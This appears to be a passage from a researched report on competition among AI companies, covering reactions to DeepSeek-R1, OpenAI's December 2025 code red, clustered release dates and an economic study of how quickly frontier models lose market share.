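Some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors released new models almost at once. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. On 29 January, nine days after R1, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, a general model that it described as better than DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's decision to release it on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday suggests hurry. R1 can have affected only the date and the publicity, however, because nine days is too short to train a large model.

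Kimi k1.5 cannot have been a response to R1's release. OpenAI's o1 better explains both models, because it had shown that a model could improve by reasoning at length, and companies in several places set out to achieve the same result. Alibaba had also previewed a reasoning model in 2024, which Guo and colleagues compared with R1's smaller versions. Competition within China also began before R1, since an earlier DeepSeek model had set off a price war there in 2024.

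Alibaba released another open model in March, intended for low-cost AI agents, according to Digital Money Box's *OpenAI to release its first ‘open’ language model since GPT-2 in 2019*. By then Alibaba had had time to change more than its release date in response to R1, but it was already publishing open models before R1, so the release alone is not evidence that it changed course.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

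OpenAI had not published the parameters of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, a user asked Altman in a Reddit question session whether OpenAI would consider doing so again. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority, VentureBeat reported. In the same session, he said of DeepSeek that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*).

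On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. According to VentureBeat, he said the company had long been thinking about this but had put other priorities first, and that "now it feels important to do". OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, 28 weeks after R1 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

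Altman's announcement did not give DeepSeek as the reason, and OpenAI had other reasons. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as competitors caught up. Experts told Tech Brew (2025) that companies in heavily regulated industries worry about sensitive data. These customers would have wanted open models even without DeepSeek. But R1 gave them a free model close to o1 that they could run on their own machines, so OpenAI could now lose them to it. DeepSeek probably led OpenAI to act on an idea it already had, though neither Altman's remarks nor the insiders' show how long OpenAI would otherwise have waited.

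### A competitor or a country

News coverage often presented R1 as a Chinese challenge to the United States. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), for example, placed o3-mini in a "U.S.-China AI arms race". Executives' interpretations varied more. Altman called DeepSeek a new competitor, and Carvill spoke of competing models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded from R1 that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. Tim Cook of Apple welcomed innovation that makes AI more efficient.

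They were more likely to bring up China, or the controls on exports to it, when discussing copying or chips. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. A spokesperson told Davies, in *'War rooms,' data theft allegations and open source*, that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to do this to leading American models. The spokesperson also said it was critically important to work with the US government to protect the best models from "adversaries and competitors". OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its output, whatever country they are in, but a rival abroad gave the company a reason to ask Washington for help. (Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but deny adding any on purpose.)

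The companies' actions mostly looked like ordinary business competition. Meta's engineers were trying to make Llama cheaper, which would have been just as useful if DeepSeek had been based in California. A free reasoning model from an American company would also have put pressure on OpenAI's subscriptions. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, added R1 to the models it offers its cloud customers. DeepSeek's nationality does help explain why R1 was a surprise, because American export controls were supposed to keep Chinese companies from getting the best chips.

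### The argument over export controls

Supporters and opponents of US export controls on AI chips both cited R1 as evidence. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 to comply with the rules, and DeepSeek bought H800s before the government restricted their sale too in October 2023.

Some people concluded that export controls on chips do not work well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of how much AI progress depends on computing power, concludes that controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. It compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about eleven times as many chip-hours, on better chips, and performed no better. Others went further and argued that the scarcity of chips had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Nvidia, which wanted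 to keep selling chips to China, called R1 an excellent advance and pointed out that the computing power it needed complied fully with the export rules.

Mok drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's use of H800 chips. Because DeepSeek had bought them before the rules tightened, Mok argued that R1 showed the controls take time to work, not that they had failed. DeepSeek acknowledged having about a quarter of its American competitors' computing power, and Liang had said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Mok therefore wanted the controls strengthened. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, suggested that DeepSeek was hiding chips because of the controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek, replied, "obviously".

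Liang's complaint is the best evidence that the controls had some effect, since he was describing his own company's difficulties half a year before R1 made the controls a political question. It does not show that the controls were worth imposing. R1 could not settle that either, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to chips.

### Products that were already nearly finished

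Because these releases came so quickly, one could object that the products were almost ready and that R1 changed only their dates and publicity. The technology site BGR made this point before o3-mini came out, noting in *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* that OpenAI had promised the model for the end of January anyway. The four tests for a response give different results for different products.

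| Response | Did it follow R1? | Did anyone give R1 as the reason? | Did a plan change? | Did it cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's war rooms | Yes, within a week | Yes, unnamed employees | Yes, engineers took on new tasks | Engineers' time |
| Release date of o3-mini | Yes, but OpenAI had announced it earlier | Wired did; Altman named no product | By a few days at most | Very little |
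| Free access to o3-mini | Yes, after three days | No | Possibly | Computing power for free users |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Yes, after ten weeks | Only indirectly | Yes, it became a priority | Development, safety work and some secrecy |

The objection holds for o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Max, but not for OpenAI's open-weight model, which was still only under discussion eleven days after R1's release. Altman said this model would need extra work before release because users could modify it. OpenAI was redirecting effort towards a kind of product it had neglected for over five years. It is not clear that OpenAI trained more in total as a result, or that Meta did.

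R1 could still have sped up AI progress in a way that Richardson's equations leave out. In those equations, countries respond to the size of each other's arsenals, but DeepSeek gave its rivals the finished model and described how it was made. If Meta's engineers learned from R1 how to train Llama for less, Meta could get a better model from the same chips, and copying would speed up progress without any increase in effort.

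DeepSeek continued to compete on price. Goldman's *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (2025) reports that V3.1, released in August 2025, was adapted to Chinese chips and priced below OpenAI's models. By November 2026 scientists were using DeepSeek's V4 models for long research projects. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports that a team modelling living cells used 75 billion DeepSeek tokens for about $3,300. Most of the tokens were repeated text, which costs less to process. As of December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind, much as Epoch AI's analyst judged DeepSeek to be in January 2025.

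## OpenAI's code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Google had declared one over ChatGPT in December 2022, and now OpenAI was defending the leading chatbot against two American competitors. In a memo to staff, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman quotes him as writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." He also postponed products that OpenAI was counting on for revenue, which makes the memo better evidence of a reaction to competitors than his promise, after DeepSeek-R1, to bring releases forward.

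### Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5

Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks before the memo and put it into its search engine on the first day. The model outperformed OpenAI's best software on several benchmarks, according to Metz, in *Not the first time OpenAI declared ‘Code Red’, top executive reveals*. A week before the memo, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the newest in a line of models popular with business customers. TechBriefly (2026) describes the code red as coming amid acclaim for both companies' models.

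Google was also gaining users. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A weekly count leaves out people who use an app only once or twice a month, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the two figures suggest.

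Website visits allow a closer comparison of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's visits fell from 6.165 billion in October, according to Similarweb data reported by Analytics India Magazine, to 5.844 billion in November. That is a 5% drop, but November is a day shorter, and visits per day fell by only about 2%. Gemini's daily visits rose by about 18% over the same month, from a much lower base. ChatGPT's traffic was barely shrinking when Altman wrote the memo, so Gemini's growth probably worried him more than any loss of users.

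OpenAI's position among business customers looked weaker. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had 27% of that market, compared with 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

### What Altman delayed and promised

OpenAI grades its internal alerts yellow, orange and red, and had already declared a "code orange" over the quality of ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was colder than its predecessor, less helpful with simple tasks and too cautious. OpenAI had released an update in November to correct this. Some of the work Altman now prioritized was therefore meant to fix OpenAI's own mistakes, and would have been needed even without Gemini 3.

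According to the Associated Press (2025), Altman used the memo to put off advertising, a personal assistant named Pulse, and agents that would help users with shopping and health. He wrote that OpenAI would postpone these projects rather than scrap them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Staff were to focus on ChatGPT's speed and reliability, image generation, and personalization, meaning how well the chatbot adapts to each user, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

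OpenAI planned to keep the alert on for eight weeks, longer than its earlier ones because of the holidays, and to end it in late January with a second large release. The alert in fact lasted until March. During that time OpenAI released:

- GPT-5.2, the promised reasoning model, on 11 December
- a new image-generating model, on 16 December
- GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, in early February
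- GPT-5.3 Instant, on 3 March
- GPT-5.4, on 5 March

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* that on 11 February Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, still hoped to ship a model that would end the code red. That model was GPT-5.4. Makwana (2026) says in *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again* that the alert lasted nearly four months, but 1 December to 5 March is 94 days, or just over three months.

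OpenAI kept the alert on even after ChatGPT's growth had recovered. In early February Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026). His message does not show how much of this growth came from the code red and how much from the new models, which OpenAI had been developing anyway. Google had not lost ground either, as the Gemini app had passed 750 million monthly users by the end of December, Tech Digest reported.

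By the time the alert ended, OpenAI was also targeting another competitor. GPT-5.4 was a model for office and business work, and *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026) called it a direct challenge to Anthropic.

### How much the delays cost

OpenAI had good reason not to postpone any revenue, because it was spending far more than it earned and needed new capital. Its internal forecasts suggested it would need about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable. Kahn and colleagues list advertising and an expanded shopping service among the major sources of revenue Altman put off. Battelle Media's *OpenAI* (2025) argued that OpenAI had needed for at least two years to launch advertisements and might now never catch up.

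The sacrifice was smaller than that suggests. OpenAI had not yet sold any advertising on ChatGPT, so it gave up future income rather than an existing business. It had also put off advertising several times earlier in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), so the code red was at most the latest cause of delay. MacRumors noted that advertisements might have driven users to other chatbots. With Gemini growing quickly, holding advertisements back was partly a way to keep users.

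The delay to advertising was also short. On 16 January 2026, 46 days after the memo and with the code red still in force, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on free users and on subscribers to its $8-a-month plan. The tests had begun by 10 February (Business Today, 2026). Two days before the announcement, Google had said that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). If OpenAI had cared only about keeping users from switching to Google, this would have been a poor time to announce the tests. Its need for money limited how long it could put off advertising, much as expense slows a country's arms build-up in Richardson's equations.

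It is less clear what happened to the other projects. In March an OpenAI spokesperson named making ChatGPT "more proactive" as a priority. That had been the purpose of Pulse, so work on it had probably resumed in some form. By mid-March, however, OpenAI's own executives considered shopping one of the ventures that had spread the company too thin.

### More effort or the same effort elsewhere

The code red mainly redirected effort. Altman moved people and computing power from several new products to OpenAI's existing chatbot to make it faster, more reliable and more personal, which does not require a more capable model. Simo told reporters that the alert was meant to "marshal resources in one particular area" and to show staff which work could wait.

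OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and a little over three weeks after Gemini 3, far too soon for a model begun in response. Simo said that it had been in the works for months and that its release date was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped with the launch. It is less clear whether the code red affected later models. Three months is long enough for a company to change a model's further training, if not to plan and complete a large new training run. No public record shows what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.4 because of the code red.

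Accounts conflict over whether the redirection also took resources from long-term research. Simo told Heath that the alert applied only to teams working on ChatGPT and product research, and that long-term research, which Altman oversees, was exempt. But a week earlier the Financial Times had reported, in an article carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff had left as a result. One was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led the company's work on reasoning. Tworek wanted to study how models could keep learning without forgetting what they already know, and resigned in January after OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources, according to The American Bazaar. Teams working on images and video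 also complained that they lacked resources, TechBriefly reported.

Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had been favouring language models for some time and the code red was only part of that. Tworek's dispute involved repeated requests and refusals, so it may well have begun before December. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research. But Simo and Chen both had an interest in reassuring researchers, and people who have resigned may exaggerate their reasons for leaving. If the Financial Times is right, a race for users can slow some kinds of progress in AI, because a company under pressure gives up research that might produce results only years later.

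Gemini 3 may have affected OpenAI's training in another way. Google said that part of the model's improvement came from pre-training, the main training run. This surprised many people in the industry, who had thought there was little left to gain there. Kahn and colleagues also report rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had failed to improve on its earlier models. This is speculative, but if the rumours were true, Gemini 3 showed OpenAI that its difficulties did not reflect a general limit, which gave it a reason to invest more in pre-training. As with DeepSeek-R1, a rival's success would have been informative as well as threatening.

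The code red does not seem to have led OpenAI to lower its safety standards the way Google's managers did in 2022, at least on paper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes an approach similar to the one for earlier models. It adds that GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a "High" level of ability in cybersecurity. However, a system card might not show whether staff had less time for testing.

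### Chen's account

Chen gave a calmer explanation of the code red than the memo did. In a December interview with Metz, he said that OpenAI had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted a "focusing effort" on a single topic. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, also presented the alert as a way to make the company focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Fortune that the company had been getting distracted by its other projects. On this view, OpenAI had taken on too much, and Gemini 3 was the occasion to correct that.

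Chen also said on a podcast that OpenAI's internal models already performed at a similar level to Gemini 3, according to Analytics India Magazine. He had an incentive to say so, but he was probably right, because GPT-5.2 soon put OpenAI back on top of many closely watched benchmarks. That means Gemini 3 did not prompt OpenAI to develop a model of that quality, and it suggests that the alarm was mostly about customers, as Google's had been three years before. Altman conceded in the memo that ChatGPT needed major improvements even with the new model.

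Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had called its earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so they were responses to competitors and do not show that this one was mere routine. On the podcast Big Technology in mid-December, Altman confirmed the one over DeepSeek and said that Gemini 3, like DeepSeek, had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products and strategy. He added that it was "good to be paranoid and act quickly" when a competitor might become a threat, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*. He expected to declare code reds once or twice a year for a long time. OpenAI has thus made a habit of reacting to rivals. The need for focus explains what a code red does better than it explains why OpenAI called one two weeks after Gemini 3.

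Chen's other remarks suggest that OpenAI would have pursued growth anyway. He told Metz that his team was concentrating on the algorithms, infrastructure and research needed to train increasingly capable models, and that everything else felt like "a little bit of annoyance or distraction". Before Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI had already committed to spending $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years. The code red changed what some of its staff did that winter, but there is no sign that it affected the spending plan.

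### The alert over Anthropic in March 2026

OpenAI was alarmed again within days of lifting the code red. On 16 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported remarks Simo had made at a recent company-wide meeting, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. She told staff that Anthropic's success with programmers and businesses should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not afford to be "distracted by side quests". "We are very much acting as if it's a code red," she said, as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Her wording suggests that OpenAI had not formally declared one.

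This time OpenAI ended projects instead of postponing them. Altman and Chen were already picking out lower-priority work, and later in March the company shut down Sora, its video-generating app. Disney had agreed in December to bring its characters to OpenAI's products, but its planned $1 billion investment collapsed after the shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That was a larger and more definite loss than delaying advertising by a few weeks. But Sora had failed to hold its audience after reaching first place in Apple's App Store, so OpenAI might have closed it even without pressure from Anthropic. In the same week OpenAI also shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, but this had little to do with rivals and was mainly because staff, advisers and investors objected.

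## How closely companies' model releases follow one another

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users and interpret images, the day before Google was due to open its annual developer conference, Google I/O. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, report that Google "largely dictated" the deadline. According to people familiar with the launch, OpenAI knew that Google was about to preview a similar model and wanted to draw attention away from it.

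OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. They asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them but said this date could not change. OpenAI denies the account and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The sources are anonymous, but there were several, and they described a real consequence, a shortened safety test. Even if they are right, Google affected only the launch date of a model that OpenAI had already trained.

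About 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream, Google posted a video on X of its own voice assistant, according to Mann, in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI*. The previous Friday, OpenAI had said that it would not present a search product, and Google's shares rose slightly on the news, Fortune (2024) reported.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). OpenAI came second, according to *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). Either company may have held back a finished model or hurried it out, but no insider has publicly explained the timing. Both companies are in San Francisco and launch products during working hours, so once they had picked the same day, the gap of minutes adds little evidence that one was reacting to the other.

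Holidays and government decisions can also bring companies' release dates together, even when the companies aren't reacting to one another. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its best models on Tuesday, Meta and Google released new ones on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Sam Altman told CNBC that everyone was releasing faster, partly because they were all back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had become available on the same day. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, the main question about any new model at that time was whether the Trump administration would allow people to use it.

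### How quickly a model loses its buyers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured what a company loses when it does not respond to rivals' releases, which dates like these do not show. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every large AI company. They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 from archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and, later, from its data service. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers.

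A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 count separately. The researchers calculated each version's share of revenue by multiplying its tokens by its listed price, then dividing by the total for all paid versions. They combined the results of many benchmarks into a single capability scale, where one unit is the standard deviation among models with a price. A version counts as frontier if its capability at launch is in the top tenth of all versions then on sale.

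The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and about 96% in a year. These periods start four weeks after launch, to give buyers time to adopt the model. A model loses share because buyers find something better. Its parameters do not wear out, so it answers as well after a year as on its first day.

A falling share did not always mean falling revenue. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest AI companies. If its paid revenue had grown only as fast as those companies' total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

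OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most. They can do so by editing one line of text, and many chose the marketplace for that reason. The data don't include large businesses with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. They also don't include users of ChatGPT and other consumer apps, but in those apps the company usually replaces the old model on the day it releases a new one. Switching speed also depends on the task. In programming, which makes up about half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play this took about seven months, and in translation the share did not fall.

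### Who takes the lost share

Rival companies release models so often that comparing the weeks after a release with quiet weeks can't show whether rivals cause the decline in a version's share. The researchers followed four well-known models, and each faced between 48 and 74 releases by other companies of versions about as capable or better, more than one every two weeks. A version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods without one nearby.

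Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at who gained the share that each version lost. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stay equally attractive in themselves. If those older versions lose share together, the cause must be better alternatives, and the researchers could credit the loss to whichever versions grew. Newer versions from other companies took 84% of what a frontier version lost in its first year. The figure varies with the method:

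| Method | Part of the loss taken by newer rival versions |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 84% |
| 95% interval from resampling the 28 versions | 63% to 112% |
| Older versions for comparison at least 12 to 45 weeks old | 76% to 90% |
| Older versions for comparison at least 52 weeks old | 53% |
| Frontier chosen from each week's new versions only | 68% |
| One company's versions treated as close substitutes | 79% |

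The part taken by rivals can exceed 100% because a version may become more attractive in itself while losing buyers to others. Every estimate in the table is above half, but the company's own next model matters more in some than in others. It accounts for 14% of the loss in the main estimate and 36% if buyers tend to stay with one company. (The parts then add up to more than 100%, for the reason just given.)

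Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February, and four weeks later the older model's share had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level. Other companies released comparable models in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to Anthropic's own release and how much to its rivals'.

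### What a company loses if it stops releasing

The researchers also derived a formula for the speed of the decline. In their model of demand, a version's share is proportional to e^(θk), where k is its capability and θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability. They estimate θ at 2.74, so an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a version's sales, relative to any alternative, by about fifteen. Suppose that one company stands still while all its competitors improve at the same rate g, and prices stay the same. If s is the company's share of the market, the logarithm of s falls each year by

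θ × (1 − s) × g

The factor (1 − s) is the part of the market that the improving competitors hold. Zhang and colleagues put s at 0.27, the share each of three equal leaders would have if other options held 19%. They measured g, the growth of the best available capability, at 1.03 standard deviations a year. A company that stopped releasing models would then lose share at a rate of

2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03 ≈ 2.06

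or 2.07 with their unrounded figures. This is in log points, and a fall of 2.07 log points leaves e^(−2.07), or about 13%, of the starting share. The company would lose about 87% in a year. That is slightly too low, because (1 − s) grows as the company shrinks. Allowing for this, its share would drop from 27% to about 2%, a loss of 92%.

For a single version, which typically has under 2% of the market, the formula gives 2.78 log points a year. The researchers' count of what other versions actually took, which used neither θ nor g, was 2.56. The formula also predicted the rate of decline well on average across twelve kinds of use, but it failed for translation, where it predicted a clear decline and there was none.

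The same formula roughly indicates how much of the pressure comes from the other leading companies. If all companies with closed models stopped improving them while open-weight models continued to advance, each company would still lose share at 0.53 log points a year, or about 41%. That is roughly a quarter of the rate for a company that stops alone. The calculation assumes that open-weight developers would keep up their pace without new closed models to learn from, which is doubtful.

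Frontier models have a short commercial life, so a badly timed release can lose a company money. A frontier training run costs between $100 million and $1 billion. The researchers estimate that to repay this, a version must be earning at a rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch. Companies can spread the cost by building several versions from one main training run, and they carry data and methods over to the next run. Even so, when a release put a company ahead of its leading competitors, its lead in capability typically shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve.

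All this gives companies a strong commercial reason to respond to each other's models. It does not show how often they do, because a company that released models on a fixed schedule and ignored its rivals would also take market share from them.

### New models instead of price cuts

AI companies that are losing buyers have seldom responded by lowering the price of a model they already sell. A price cut would be quick, and the research on airlines suggests that firms respond fastest with moves that take little effort. Zhang and colleagues found that developers changed the listed price of a closed model in only 4.8% of months. Price changes on older models explain almost none of the share that a frontier version lost.

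DeepSeek-R1 was a good test of whether rivals would respond with price cuts, since it cost a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for o1. In the eight weeks after its release, the researchers counted only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter. Five were DeepSeek's own and three were Meta's. Price changes of any kind were less frequent than usual. OpenAI offered its lower price on a new model, o3-mini.

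The price of a given level of capability still fell by about 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money. Demand estimates suggest why companies prefer releasing better models to cutting prices. A better model brings in more buyers without a lower price. By the main estimate, halving a model's price would raise its share by only about 60%, so the company would earn less than before. Other estimates in the study show buyers responding much more strongly to price, in some cases enough for a cut to pay.

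Price competition may have become more direct. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September 2026. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, which it had released in July. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6. Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, called it a price war and said both companies were also cutting prices on their most expensive existing models.

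Companies may well have found real savings and passed them on because of competition, since a company without rivals would have less reason to do so. Prices on OpenRouter have also begun to change more often. Among models whose developers set their own prices, the rate rose from one change per model per year in 2024 to four in 2026. However, across all paid models on the marketplace, price rises in 2026 were nearly as common as cuts.

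### Why the researchers call it a preemption game

A company gains more share by being ahead of its rivals than it loses by being equally far behind. If three leaders are level, one that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead raises its share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14%. The frontier advances by 0.3 standard deviations in about three and a half months. A company that spent half its time ahead and half behind by this amount would average 30%, more than the 27% it would get by staying level.

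Zhang and colleagues call the race a preemption game, a contest in which each side gains by moving before its rival, so each side's best time to move depends on the other's. If its rivals keep pace, a company does better to jump ahead, or to save its money and fall behind for a while, than to match them.

The researchers simulated the contest with two identical companies. Each month, each company either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the current research frontier or lets its existing model age. They then compared the result with a cartel, which sets both companies' releases to maximise their joint profit, and with a planner who also counts the benefit to buyers. The table gives releases per company per year.

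| Cost of a release, as % of yearly market revenue | Competing companies | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

When releases are cheap, the two companies take turns, each releasing a model one or two months after the other, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. When releases are expensive, the companies still alternate, but their releases are five or six months apart. The leading companies in reality make about four to six releases a year.

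When costs are low, the two competing companies release models a third to a half more often than a cartel would, but when costs are high, only about a tenth more often. The difference is a rough measure of how much rivalry adds. Most releases in the simulation would therefore happen even if the two companies didn't compete, because buyers could still leave for open-weight models and a better model is worth more to them.

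The simulation cannot show whether companies speed up one another's research. It assumes that the frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever the two companies do, so they can choose only how often to release models that match it. A cartel that released less often would let its products fall further behind its research, but the research would advance just as fast.

The simulated companies never release models in the same month, but OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in both February and September 2026. The simulation leaves out competition for press coverage and waits for government approval or holidays. The lead also alternates less regularly on OpenRouter than in the simulation, with Anthropic earning the largest revenue there in 106 of 116 weeks.

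### Whether the race is too fast for buyers

Competing companies might release models too often, since each is partly trying to take customers from the others. When a company releases a better model, part of its gain is taken from rivals rather than newly created. Economists call this business stealing, and it encourages companies to invest more than is best for everyone together. But a better model also gives buyers benefits that the company cannot charge for, which encourages it to invest too little.

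Zhang and colleagues compared the two effects. If companies set prices to maximise profit given their rivals' prices, the ratio of business stealing to the buyers' uncharged benefit depends only on market shares:

(1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.74

Here 0.19 is the share of open-weight and other outside options, and 0.27 is the company's own share. By this standard, the companies invest too little in capability, because the ratio is below one. With other estimates of prices and profit margins, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89. The planner in the simulation likewise releases models more often than the competing companies do.

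The calculation behind this result counts only profits, buyers' gains and the cost of computing power. It leaves out shortened safety tests, like the one OpenAI's staff described for GPT-4o, and the risk of disaster, which other models of the race include. It also assumes that rivals' plans stay fixed, and the simulation that lets them change has a stable outcome only for some release costs.

### Anthropic's one-week gap

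Zhang and colleagues also looked at actual release dates. In the part of their data that ends in May 2026, they counted 30 new frontier versions, eight of them from Anthropic. The median Anthropic version arrived one week after a frontier release by another company. They infer that some of Anthropic's gains were a response to rivals. But when rivals release often, any date is likely to fall soon after one of their releases.

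The study does not compare the gap with what chance would produce. The following rough calculation, which is not from the study, does so. Other companies released 22 frontier versions in about 116 weeks, or 0.19 a week. If Anthropic's dates had nothing to do with theirs, and theirs came at random at a steady rate, the chance that the latest one was no more than t weeks old would be

1 − e^(−0.19t)

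This reaches one half, the median, at

t = 0.693 × 116 / 22 ≈ 3.7 weeks

The median gap of one week is much shorter than 3.7 weeks, but it is based on only eight releases. Each release has about a 17% chance of falling within a week of a rival's. For the median to be one week, roughly five of the eight must do so, and the chance of that is about 0.5%.

The result depends heavily on rounding. The data are weekly, so a release on a Monday and another on the Sunday of the following week may count as one week apart, even though the gap is 13 days. If a "one-week" gap means that the rival's release came in the same calendar week or the one before, the chance that a single release falls within that gap by coincidence rises from 17% to 32%. The chance of five out of eight doing so rises to about 7%, which is too high to rule out coincidence.

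The number of frontier versions is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers count 62 that entered between March 2024 and April 2026, about twice the 30 they use for Anthropic's gap. If the larger number is right and rivals released the same proportion of those versions, the expected median gap shrinks to about 1.8 weeks, and a one-week gap is no longer surprising. Rivals' releases also come in bunches, as they did in September 2026, so the assumption of a steady rate doesn't hold. This bunching can make short gaps more or less common, depending on whether Anthropic's releases fall in the same busy weeks.

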